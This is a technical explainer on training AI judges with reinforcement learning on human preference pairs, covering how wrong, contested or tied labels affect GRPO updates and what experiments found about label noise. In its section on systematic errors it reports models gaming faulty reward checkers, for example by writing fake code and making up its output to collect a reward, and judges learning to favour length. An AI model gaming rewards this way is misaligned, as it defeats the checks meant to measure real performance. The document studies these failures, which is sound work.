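# Filtering contested human preference pairs before rewarding judges for verdict correctness

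## How a judge is trained on its verdicts

Developers tune chat assistants partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the assistant is then trained to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. The older kind, a scalar reward model, takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. More recently, researchers have also trained judges, often called generative reward models. A judge is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses, reasons about them in writing, and then names the better one.

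A judge trains on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks one response as preferred. A program rewards the judge if it names the labeled response, regardless of its reasoning. If the label is wrong, the program rewards the wrong judgment. Dropping, filtering or relabeling doubtful pairs before training is meant to prevent this, but it also removes some good pairs.

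### One pair and one rollout

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a family of judges with 7 to 32 billion parameters and work through one pair in full. The prompt is a short query about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Response A is a bare list of eleven items, which includes anemia, jaundice and breathlessness, but also "painful red or yellow skin lesions" and vision loss. Response B explains what the disease is, describes seven symptoms in a sentence or two each, and ends with advice to see a healthcare provider. Chen and colleagues treat B as the right choice.

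A rollout is one sampled judgment on one pair, reasoning and verdict together. The instructions given to RM-R1 ask it to sort the task first. If the task is math, code or anything else that needs multi-step inference, the judge solves the problem itself and checks both responses against its own solution. If the task is ordinary chat, it writes a weighted list of criteria. On the sickle-cell pair it chose chat and gave accuracy 40% of the weight, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%. It then marked A down because skin lesions and vision loss are not typical of the disease, and ended with the verdict B. (The second complaint is shaky, since damage to the retina is a known complication of sickle-cell disease.)

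On the same pair, a differently trained judge chose A instead, praising its wide range of symptoms. It weighted relevance at 40% and comprehensiveness and clarity at 30% each, with no criterion for accuracy. Both judgments are orderly and sound competent. Training treats them differently only because one verdict matches the label.

### The training loop

For each pair the program samples several rollouts from the current judge. RM-R1 uses seven, with enough randomness in the sampling that they can differ. The program reads the verdict from a fixed place in each rollout, compares it with the label and assigns the verdict reward. Chen and colleagues define it, in slightly fuller notation, as

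$$
R(j) = \begin{cases} +1, & \hat{l} = l \\ -1, & \hat{l} \neq l \end{cases}
$$

Here $j$ is the whole text of the rollout and $\hat{l}$ is the verdict extracted from it. The label $l$ is $a$ or $b$, depending on which response is preferred.

Papers across the field use the same rule with small changes. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses +1 and -1 and does not allow the judge to declare a tie. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) writes the standard version with 1 and 0, but its own method splits the reward equally between the verdict and the judge's own solution to the prompt. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still uses the rule, with a positive reward for a match with the human label and -1 for anything else.

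The rewards then go into GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which scores each rollout against the others sampled for the same pair. The score is the advantage:

$$
\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}
$$

$r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all the pair's rollouts, of which RM-R1 has seven. $\hat{A}_i$ is positive if the rollout's reward is above the group's average and negative if it is below.

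Suppose five of the seven rollouts match the label and two do not. The rewards are then five 1s and two -1s, with a mean of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.90. Each matching rollout gets an advantage of about 0.63 and each of the others about -1.58, so each rollout in the minority carries two and a half times the weight, in the opposite direction. Rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes any shift or change of scale. The choice between -1 and 0 therefore makes no difference under GRPO, as long as only the verdict is rewarded. If all seven rollouts agree, every reward equals the mean and the verdict reward contributes nothing to the update, whether the verdicts are right or wrong.

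The update raises the probability of the text in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the rest. To limit the change, GRPO removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a set fraction (20% in RM-R1) from its value before the update, and a small penalty grows as the judge drifts from the model it was when reinforcement learning began. Every token in a rollout shares that rollout's advantage, so in the sickle-cell example the update would treat the sensible decision to weight accuracy highest the same way as the doubtful remark about vision loss.

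RM-R1 has a stage before this loop that also depends on the dataset's labels. Chen and colleagues first had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write judgments for the judge to imitate. About a quarter of these disagreed with the label and were counted as incorrect, mostly on harder chat tasks. For those pairs, they gave OpenAI's o3 the failed judgment and the label's answer, and o3 wrote new reasoning that reached that answer. So where a strong model disagreed with the label, the procedure kept the label and produced an argument for it. The final set held slightly under 9,000 judgments.

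### The same label in a scalar reward model

A scalar reward model gets something different out of the same pair. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, replace the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number and train it on the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)
$$

$r_\theta(x, y)$ is the score that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to response $y$ on prompt $x$. The label determines which response is $y_c$ (chosen) and which is $y_r$ (rejected). $\sigma$ maps the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score to a value between 0 and 1, which can be read as the predicted probability that an annotator prefers $y_c$. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2, the loss rises to 2.13.

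A scalar reward model's loss includes the label directly, so the gradient for every parameter can be computed without sampling. A judge's verdict comes at the end of a long sampled text, and whether it matches the label is not differentiable, so judges need reinforcement learning and can learn only from the verdicts they happen to produce. A scalar model can also express doubt by giving two similar responses nearly the same score, while a judge has to pick one every time, so its doubt shows only in its wording or in how its verdicts split across rollouts.

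### How researchers measure judges

Papers in this area often use three benchmarks. RewardBench contains 2,985 prompts covering ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Each prompt has a chosen and a rejected response, and the benchmark measures how often a model ranks the chosen one higher. RM-Bench tests whether a model notices small content errors and is not swayed by style, for instance when the incorrect response is longer or more heavily formatted than the correct one. JudgeBench tests whether a model can identify the correct response in a pair where the other is incorrect, across general knowledge, logical reasoning, math and coding.

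These benchmarks are not equally trustworthy. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, consider RewardBench no longer relevant for the strongest reward models. The best scores exceed 95%, formatting reveals the chosen response in some of the math pairs, and GPT-4 decided some of the labels in the harder chat category. A one-point gain on RewardBench is therefore weak evidence that a judge has improved. RM-Bench leaves small open models more room to improve, though perhaps not the largest models. Zhang and colleagues report RM-Bench scores of 82.7% for their 8-billion-parameter judge and 93.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

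On these tests, judges do somewhat better than scalar models. Wang and colleagues trained both kinds on their human-labeled data. Their best judges scored 84.2% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, against 82.4% and 73.7% for their best scalar models, but needed more than a hundred times the compute per comparison. The two kinds started from different base models, so the gap is not purely an effect of the written reasoning. Chen and colleagues made a tighter comparison. They took the same 32-billion-parameter model after the imitation stage and trained it in two ways on the full data, once to output the labeled answer directly and once by reinforcement learning on sampled judgments. The direct version scored 91.2% on RewardBench and 76.7% on RM-Bench, and the reinforcement-learning version scored 91.4% and 79.1%.

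### How people's ratings become a label

For HelpSteer3-Preference, a public dataset from Nvidia with more than 40,000 pairs, Wang and colleagues collected three to five independent ratings per pair, on a scale from -3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They kept the three ratings that agreed most with each other, averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 1 average 1.67, which rounds to 2, so the second response is preferred. A judge's verdict reward depends only on which response is preferred, so it is the same whether all three ratings were 3 or all three were 1.

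Four terms describe what can be doubtful about a label.

- A contested pair is one whose label is open to doubt because annotators, models, or annotators and models disagree about it. Example: the annotators chose B, and a strong model picks A in six rollouts out of seven.
- A tie is a pair whose combined ratings favor neither response. Example: ratings of 1, 1 and -1 average 0.33 and round to 0, although two of the three annotators leaned towards the second response.
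- A low-margin pair is one whose ratings or reward scores favor one response only slightly. Example: three ratings of 1.
- A wrong label is one that a careful annotator following the guidelines would reverse. Example: someone labels the sickle-cell pair A after counting eleven symptoms against seven and checking none of them.

Any filter that removes pairs because annotators disagreed on them will discard some correct labels and keep some wrong ones. Annotators may disagree on a correctly labeled pair because one of them was careless, and they may agree on a wrong label because they all missed the same error.

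### Who labeled RM-R1's training pairs

Most of the labels in RM-R1's training set did not come from people. Chen and colleagues list the set's seven sources by size. Five of them come from a collection by Liu and colleagues, who record who or what labeled each one.

| Source | Pairs | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3.1) | 29,682 | Scores from ArmoRM, a reward model |
| Math-DPO-10K | 10,000 | Correct against incorrect reasoning step |
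| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 8,000 | Working code against code with a planted bug |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | Human ratings of helpfulness |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | A rule applied to human safety annotations |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3) | 2,030 | Scores from ArmoRM |

That makes 72,146 pairs. In 44% of them, the preferred response was chosen using ArmoRM's scores. For the Magpie pairs, ArmoRM scored five responses to each prompt, and the highest-scoring became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Another 25% come from math and code, where correctness can in principle be checked, and GPT-4 accounts for 12%. The safety pairs, 9% of the total, follow a mechanical rule under which a refusal wins if the prompt is harmful and a compliant answer wins if it is benign.

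Only HelpSteer2, at 10%, records which response people found more helpful. Annotators scored each response individually from 0 to 4, using the scale in *HelpSteer2* (2024), and the higher-scoring response became the preferred one.

Even checkable preference labels can come partly from a model. The two responses in a Math-DPO-10K pair share the same correct opening steps, then diverge into a preferred and a dispreferred continuation (*Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization*, 2024). According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), stronger language models sorted the steps into chosen and rejected. These labels can still be verified in a way that a preference between two essays cannot.

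Given the ten percent figure, human disagreement is probably a minor issue for RM-R1 over the whole set. It matters more for chat, because HelpSteer2 supplies more than 40% of the pairs that Chen and colleagues class as chat data.

They had already removed Magpie Ultra, which made up about 30% of Liu and colleagues' collection, because its rejected responses all contained a chat-formatting marker that the accepted ones lacked. The labels may have been correct, but a judge could have earned full reward by detecting the marker, whatever reasoning it gave.

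Other training sets use a different mix of data. *Reward Reasoning Model* used about 420,000 pairs, including 80,000 labeled by GPT-4o and 180,000 built from other sources, mostly questions with verifiable answers. Later sets are smaller and include human preferences from HelpSteer3. Sun and colleagues combined these with math and knowledge questions, for 20,000 pairs in total. Zhang and colleagues used 30,000 samples from HelpSteer3, code, math, WildGuard and OffsetBias, but none of the Magpie pairs that make up the largest part of RM-R1's data.

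## What a wrong label does when the reward is binary

Under GRPO, a wrong label pushes the judge's training on that pair in the opposite direction from the right label, and by the same amount. Over a whole dataset, the damage depends on how many labels are wrong, and probably even more on whether the wrong ones have something in common.

### One group of eight

Suppose a judge produces eight rollouts on one pair, choosing the better response in six and the worse one in two. If the label is right, the six get a reward of 1 and the two get 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each of the six gets an advantage of 0.25/0.433, or +0.58, and each of the two gets -0.75/0.433, or -1.73. If the label is wrong, the two get a reward of 1 and the six get 0. The mean drops to 0.25 and the standard deviation stays the same.

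| | Each of the six right verdicts | Each of the two wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Right label | +0.58 | -1.73 |
| Wrong label | -0.58 | +1.73 |

A wrong label flips the sign of every advantage without changing its size. The judge gave the right verdict three times out of four, but the update makes that verdict less likely.

A wrong label harms the judge's reasoning as well as its verdict. If someone had labeled the sickle-cell pair A, training would have favored praising the longer list of symptoms over checking whether each symptom belongs on it. A six-to-two vote against the label is also some evidence that the label is wrong, but GRPO does not use that evidence.

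### How hard one label pushes

The same calculation works for any split. Let $p$ be the share of rollouts that give the right verdict. With a right label, the mean reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the two advantages are

$$
A_{\text{right}} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}
$$

Now treat the judge as making a single choice between two verdicts, governed by the log-odds $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A small increase in $z$ raises the log-probability of the right verdict at the rate $1-p$ and changes that of the wrong verdict at the rate $-p$. The update multiplies each rollout's advantage by its rate and averages over the group:

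$$
p \cdot A_{\text{right}} \cdot (1-p) + (1-p) \cdot A_{\text{wrong}} \cdot (-p) = \sqrt{p(1-p)}
$$

With a correct label, the push on the log-odds of the right verdict is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A wrong label changes the sign of both advantages, so the push becomes $-\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In the group of eight, the push is +0.43 with a correct label and -0.43 with a wrong one.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive an equivalent result for any task where an answer is either good or bad. In their version, the probability of a bad answer falls at a rate proportional to $[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$. The extra factor of $p(1-p)$ comes from converting log-odds into probability.

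For eight rollouts, the size of the push depends on the split as follows.

| Split of verdicts | 8 to 0 | 7 to 1 | 6 to 2 | 5 to 3 | 4 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the push | 0 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

A wrong label has no effect when all the verdicts in a group agree, because the training signal is then zero. If a judge gives the right verdict on a pair 99% of the time, about 92% of its groups of eight are unanimous, compared with only about 10% if it is right 75% of the time. Wrong labels therefore do most of their harm on pairs where the judge's verdicts vary. People probably find many of these pairs hard too, so a disproportionate share of the labeling errors would fall where they affect training most.

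If training returns to the same pair, the push from a right label shrinks as it moves a judge at 75% towards unanimity, while the push from a wrong label grows until the judge is evenly split. Under Rad and colleagues' equation, raising the judge from 75% to 95% takes about two and a half times as many steps as lowering it from 75% to 50%.

### When a share of the labels is wrong

Training never sees one pair in isolation, and what the judge learns on one pair affects its verdicts on similar ones. Suppose a share $e$ of the labels on a set of similar pairs is wrong, and the judge splits about equally on all of them. The net push is then

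$$
(1-e)\sqrt{p(1-p)} - e\sqrt{p(1-p)} = (1-2e)\sqrt{p(1-p)}
$$

With 10% of labels wrong, the average training signal favoring the better response is 80% as strong as it would be with correct labels. With 30% wrong, it is 40% as strong. At 50% it is zero, and beyond that the judge learns to prefer the worse response.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) arrive at the same factor for code generation in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. If every reward $r$ in a group becomes $1-r$, the advantages change sign exactly, so flipping whole groups with probability $e$ multiplies the average advantage by $(1-2e)$. A wrong preference label flips a judge's whole group in this way. Plesner et al. also note that the scaling can fail once GRPO's clipping takes effect, so the formula best describes the start of an update.

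Scattered errors mostly cancel out. If 40% of labels are wrong at random, the wrong labels outnumber the right ones among 100 similar pairs only about 2% of the time. The judge usually still moves in the right direction, but at a fifth of the speed it would with correct labels.

If a right label counts as +1, a wrong one as -1 and a dropped pair as 0, the formula also implies that removing a set of pairs lowers the total push whenever fewer than half of their labels are wrong. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 pairs are contested and 30% of their labels are wrong, compared with 5% for the other 800. The contested pairs contribute 80 and the others contribute 720. Dropping the contested pairs cuts the total from 800 to 720, but raises the average per pair from 0.8 to 0.9. Relabeling all 200 correctly would raise the total to 920.

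Dropping these pairs therefore loses some useful training signal if a developer goes through the data only once, but it can help if the number of updates is fixed and the judge still learns from repeating the cleaner pairs. This calculation assumes that every pair has an equal effect on the judge and that label errors are random, and the second assumption is more doubtful.

### Errors that do not average out

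The share $e$ in the formula is the share of wrong labels within one kind of pair, which can be very different from the share over the whole dataset. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs (10%) have wrong labels. In 100 of the pairs, the worse response is also the longer one, and the annotators, who favor longer responses, got 60 of those wrong. The other 900 pairs contain the remaining 40 errors. On those 900, the push toward the correct verdict is 91% of what it would be with correct labels. On the 100, the factor is 1 - 2 × 0.6 = -0.2, so the judge learns to choose the longer response when it is the worse one, and more data of the same kind would reinforce this.

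*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes random from systematic errors in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer a model gives to a math or coding problem. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is actually correct. It is systematic if its probability also depends on the particular problem or answer, for instance when the checker accepts any answer that contains a certain word. The rate of random errors stays constant during training, but the rate of systematic errors can rise or fall because the model can learn to trigger or avoid them.

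They tested this by adding faults to a perfect checker and training two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 - 993.538 + 740.756. Moderate random noise delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. The same was true when the checker rejected right answers in a certain format, because the models learned to avoid that format. Wrongly accepting answers was much worse. A checker that accepted answers that were merely close was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, and learning stalled.

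Two other faults rewarded any output that contained a chosen word. With "Certainly", the model opened with the word, and its arithmetic was still mostly sound. With "python", it wrote something that looked like code and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the clean checker, in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards. Egashira and colleagues found that the initial error rate did not predict which outcome would follow, and that training could collapse even when the checker at first accepted very few wrong answers.

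A judge cannot earn a reward by putting a special word in its reasoning, because the program reads only the verdict. It can, however, learn to base the verdict on a visible property of the two responses, such as length, heavy formatting or a confident tone. Two results from the arithmetic experiments seem relevant. Damage was greater when the model already produced the trigger often, which suggests that a judge that already favours longer responses is especially exposed. The model also did not exploit a fault that took effect only half the time, which fits the net-push formula. If length decides the label in only half of the conflicting cases, $e$ is 0.5 and the push towards length is zero.

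This kind of damage is hard to see from the training curve because the judge's reward rises as it learns the annotators' taste. Its accuracy on held-out pairs also rises if the same annotators labeled them.

Errors can also persist on a single pair, because its label stays the same each time training returns to it. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the program flips rewards at random, independently on each visit. With a 20% flip rate and ten visits, a problem has only about a 0.6% chance of getting reversed rewards on more than half of them. With fixed labels, a fifth of the pairs would get reversed rewards on all ten visits. These errors could still cancel out across similar pairs, but the judge would have ten chances to memorize the wrong verdict on each mislabeled pair.

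### A wrong answer key in mathematics

Most experiments on label noise in reinforcement learning use mathematics or code, and a wrong label in mathematics usually has less effect than a wrong preference label. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12 but the answer key gives 15. If none of the eight rollouts answers 15, all of them earn 0 and the group contributes nothing, as if the problem had been removed from training.

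Suppose instead that five rollouts answer 12, one answers 15 and two give other wrong answers. The rollout that answers 15 matches the key and gets +2.65, and each of the other seven gets -0.38. The wrong key does harm here, but the five correct rollouts get the same penalty as the two other wrong ones.

Some researchers train models without an answer key, using the most common answer in each group of rollouts as the label. Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of one such run, only 37% of these labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Most of the wrong labels were answers that few rollouts gave, so most wrong answers still correctly earned 0.

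A judge comparing two responses has only two possible verdicts, so a wrong label rewards every wrong verdict and no right one. If 37% of the labels were correct, 37% of the judge's rewards would be correct, and the net training signal would be -0.26 times the signal from clean labels. Experiments in mathematics can make noise look less harmful than it would be for a judge, because a wrong label there need not match the model's wrong answers. The closest comparisons are experiments in which the wrong label is an answer the model often gives, or in which the researchers reverse the rewards.

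### Experiments that found serious damage

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that, on the MATH-500 benchmark, a model trained entirely on incorrect math answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked a random sample of 20 of those incorrect answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the key listed only one, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognize an equivalent expression.

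They then used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to every problem, compared the "incorrect" labels against these lists with a program and a second model, and inspected samples by hand. They removed the 16.4% of the data whose labels were or might be correct, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

Zhu and Kang got a different result with the cleaned-up errors. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per problem. Trained only on wrong answers, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the version trained on clean data, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. Averaged over the benchmarks, the loss grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers to 9.8 points with 100%. With 50% wrong answers, five modified training algorithms, including one that corrects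 for a known error rate, gave no consistent improvement.

During training, the model earned 149% more reward on the wrong answers than on the right ones. The wrong answers had come from the same model, so it already tended to produce them, and training strengthened that tendency. A judge that shares its annotators' biases would be in a similar position. Its reward would look healthy, and a developer watching only the reward might prefer the noisier dataset.

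Zhu and Kang also replaced each answer with a random integer between 1 and 1,000, a label the model had no tendency to produce. The model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it had started. By the reasoning above, the effect should have been small, because hardly any rollout would match. The few accidental matches may explain the drop, since a single match among 16 rollouts has an advantage of 3.87, regardless of the reasoning that produced it. Whatever the cause, the result is a reason not to rely too heavily on the simple formula.

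Zhu and Kang's second experiment used real annotation errors. BIRD is a dataset of questions paired with SQL database queries, and training compares the result of the model's query with that of the reference query. For each of 600 items, one author made any needed corrections and another verified them, which changed 372 items. Five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1% higher after training on the corrected items than on the originals.

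This is probably the best evidence in the group that natural labeling errors matter, because the experiment used real errors and also corrected the test set. But the error rate was high, with 372 of the 600 items (62%) faulty. The experiment also repaired those items instead of dropping them, so it doesn't show whether dropping them would have helped.

### Experiments that found little damage

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found less harm from a similar kind of error. They took up to 2,048 mathematics problems, science problems or graph puzzles and replaced some of the answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of answers replaced, most models still performed close to how they did with no answers replaced.

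Beyond that, the models differed. Qwen models kept improving on math and science with up to 70% wrong answers. At 50%, Llama models were already clearly worse on math and science, as was Qwen on graph puzzles. On math, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast regardless of how many answers were wrong, which suggests that it was memorizing answers without learning how to find them. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to earlier training. A small Llama model learned well with 70% wrong answers after further training on 52 billion tokens of mathematics and on examples of worked-out reasoning. Training on the examples alone was not enough at that noise level.

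The tolerance for 70% wrong answers in mathematics almost certainly does not carry over to judges. In mathematics, sound reasoning helps on many problems, while the common wrong answers come from many different mistakes, so the 30% of labels that are correct can probably still move the model in a consistent direction. A judge has only two verdicts, and choosing the worse response is a single consistent behavior that 70% of the labels would reward. The net training signal would then be -0.4 times the signal from clean labels.

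Plesner and colleagues' experiments are closer to a judge's situation in this respect. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems with three unit tests each, and reversed all the test results for a whole group at a chosen rate. The model trained without reversals scored 89.0% on 90 held-out problems. The score fell by no more than 1 point at flip rates up to 20%, by 2 points at 30%, and substantially at 40% and above. These measurements are fairly imprecise. At a flip rate of 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

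They also ran a small test on multiple-choice science questions, which are more like a choice between two responses. Accuracy rose from 54.0% to 60.0% with clean rewards and to 60.3% with rewards reversed in 30% of the groups. The test used a variant of GRPO, with one run per setting and the best checkpoint chosen afterwards, so it is only weak evidence.

Flipping whole groups did less damage than flipping individual rollouts. At a 10% rate, Qwen3 8B reached 89.1% with whole groups flipped and 86.4% with single rollouts flipped, against 90.0% for the clean version. These figures are from the best checkpoints, with two runs for the single-rollout setting. Suppose all eight of a judge's rollouts give the right verdict. A wrong label gives them all a reward of 0, so the update vanishes. If a fault instead flips the reward for only one rollout, that rollout gets an advantage of -2.65, and training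 penalizes a correct verdict. Experiments that flip single rollouts may therefore overstate the harm from a wrong label.

Rad and colleagues ran experiments of this type. They summarize a faulty checker by $J$, the rate at which it accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. In their theory, the model improves when $J$ is positive, drifts when $J$ is zero and gets worse when $J$ is negative. For a judge, a wrong label makes the checker accept the wrong verdict and reject the right one, so both error rates equal $e$ and $J = 1 - 2e$. Their results can therefore be placed on the same scale. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which started at about 12.8%, for two passes over roughly 10,000 programming problems.

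| $J$ | Wrong labels that would give a judge the same $J$ | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 15% | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 35% | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 35% | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| -0.1 | 55% | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The drop below $J = 0$ is large. Rad and colleagues argue that above $J = 0$, noise affects the speed of learning but not the final performance. The table does not quite establish this, since every noisy run ended below the clean one after the same number of steps. They explain that the noisy runs had not finished learning, which is plausible, but they did not train long enough to confirm it.

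Their own theory also gives a reason why judges might never catch up. It applies to training without a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and judges such as RM-R1 have one. With the penalty, training settles where the push from the labels balances the pull back towards the starting point. If the log-odds start at $z_0$, and $k$ is the strength of the reward relative to the penalty, adapting their equation to wrong labels gives a balance at

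$$
z^* = z_0 + k(1-2e)\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)}
$$

where $p^*$ is the share of right verdicts at that point. For a judge that starts at 60% with $k = 10$, the final share is 94% with clean labels, 90% with 20% wrong, 86% with 30% wrong and 78% with 40% wrong. The value of $k$ is arbitrary, but the pattern does not depend on it. Scattered errors well below 50% cost a judge some accuracy that further training on the same labels will not recover.

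### Why the results differ, and what applies to judges

Gupta and Joshi attribute most of the disagreement to the type of error. They say the reassuring studies used random flips, while Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that followed the model's own mistakes. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Rahman and colleagues also used the model's own mistakes.

The share of wrong answers seems to matter at least as much. The largest losses Zhu and Kang found come from datasets where 62% or 100% of the labels were wrong, while most of the near-clean results come from error rates of 30% or less. Some Qwen models still improved at higher error rates, but other models were clearly worse by the time the error rate reached 50%. At a 10% error rate, Zhu and Kang found a loss of only 1.5 points, which other researchers might well call near-clean.

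The effect of wrong labels also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), who reversed the rewards for whole questions. With 40% of questions reversed, a Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% with clean rewards. A Llama model collapsed with 30% reversed, where the net-push formula predicts only slower learning.

Some of Qwen's apparent resilience may come from memorized test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, while Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8%. A model that has memorized the test can appear to improve under almost any reward, because training only has to bring out what it memorized. Zhu and Kang partly avoid this by including competition problems published after the model's release.

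Wu and colleagues then trained the same Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic, which it could not have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards did not reliably improve it, and inverted rewards, given for every wrong answer and no right one, quickly made it worse. For a judge, inverted rewards are equivalent to a dataset in which every label is wrong.

None of these experiments trained a judge on preference pairs, and Zhu and Kang note that they did not test open-ended tasks. A wrong label still reverses the update when training a judge, because this follows from the reward rule. A judge can probably tolerate 10 to 20% of scattered wrong labels and lose a few points at most, given how small the losses were when Plesner and colleagues reversed whole groups. The evidence for tolerating 30% is weaker, because their errors changed each time an example was revisited,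 while errors in a preference dataset stay fixed.

Even if training tolerates scattered errors, errors that share a cause may still harm it. Plesner and colleagues saw something like this when they replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter checker, the trained model peaked at 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter checker, it peaked at 70.4% and then declined, while the checker's reward kept rising. Both checkers accepted more than 90% of the right results, but the smaller one also accepted more wrong ones. Each checker was used in only one run, and the two differed in more than one way, so the cause is uncertain.

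Someone preparing preference data therefore needs more than a single estimate of the error rate. It would be more useful to have careful annotators recheck a sample of pairs and to calculate the rate separately for pairs where the worse response is longer, more heavily formatted or more confident. A rate above 50% in any of these groups would mean that training is teaching the judge the wrong rule for that group, even if the overall error rate is low.

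## Why human labels conflict: mistakes, near-ties and real disagreement

The net-push formula assumes that every pair has a right verdict, so a label is either right or wrong. That assumption suits arithmetic, but when people compare two chat responses, they also disagree over pairs that have no right verdict. Researchers often call all of these conflicts noise.

### Three kinds of conflict

An annotator makes a mistake when one response is better by the guidelines and the annotator picks the other. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu et al., 2025) discusses a likely example. The prompt describes a South Korean film, asks which of 14 categories the text belongs to, and tells the model to answer with only a number. Both responses give the right number, 13, but break the rule by explaining it. The rejected response stops after two short sentences, while the chosen one adds more texts and categorizes them, sometimes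 wrongly. An automatic scorer set this label, but a person who checked only the opening number could have chosen the same response.

A near-tie is a pair whose responses are about equally good. Suppose a user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened, and the responses are "It opened in 1889" and "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889". An annotator who has to pick one will decide on a minor difference, and might pick the other tomorrow. Average ratings do not always identify near-ties. Ratings of 3, 0 and -3 average 0, so the pair counts as a tie even though two of the three annotators had strong, opposite preferences.

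Real disagreement occurs when careful annotators split because they want different things from a response. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses factors to consider in 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. Annotators will not settle which is better by taking more care, because some people want the factors and others want a short answer.

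Some pairs fit two of these descriptions. Another prompt in Zhang and colleagues' data reads "!! Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals ??". One response claims the expression cannot be evaluated, and the other offers a possible interpretation. The obvious reading is 27 - 7 = 20, so a vote for the first response looks like a mistake. But an annotator could work out the 20 and still want an assistant to decline garbled input. Zhang and colleagues class the pair as a disagreement about refusals. One test would be to show the annotator the calculation. If she changes her vote, it was a mistake, and if she keeps it, the disagreement is real.

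### What votes alone cannot settle

If 100 annotators split evenly on a pair, we can't tell why from the votes alone. They may all have guessed, half may firmly want the short answer and half the long one, or nobody may have had a preference but the form required a choice.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that anonymous binary votes reveal only which way a group leans overall. It also proves that two additions are together enough to separate the sources of disagreement: asking the same annotators again, which shows whether their preferences last, and letting them abstain, which shows whether they had a preference.

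*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models, where one person rated the same response to the same prompt twice and gave scores 15 to 90 points apart. The search kept only gaps of at least 15 points, so these cases don't show how often people contradict themselves. Annotators also differ in what they call a tie. In the expert aesthetic comparisons of *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), the share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7% across annotators.

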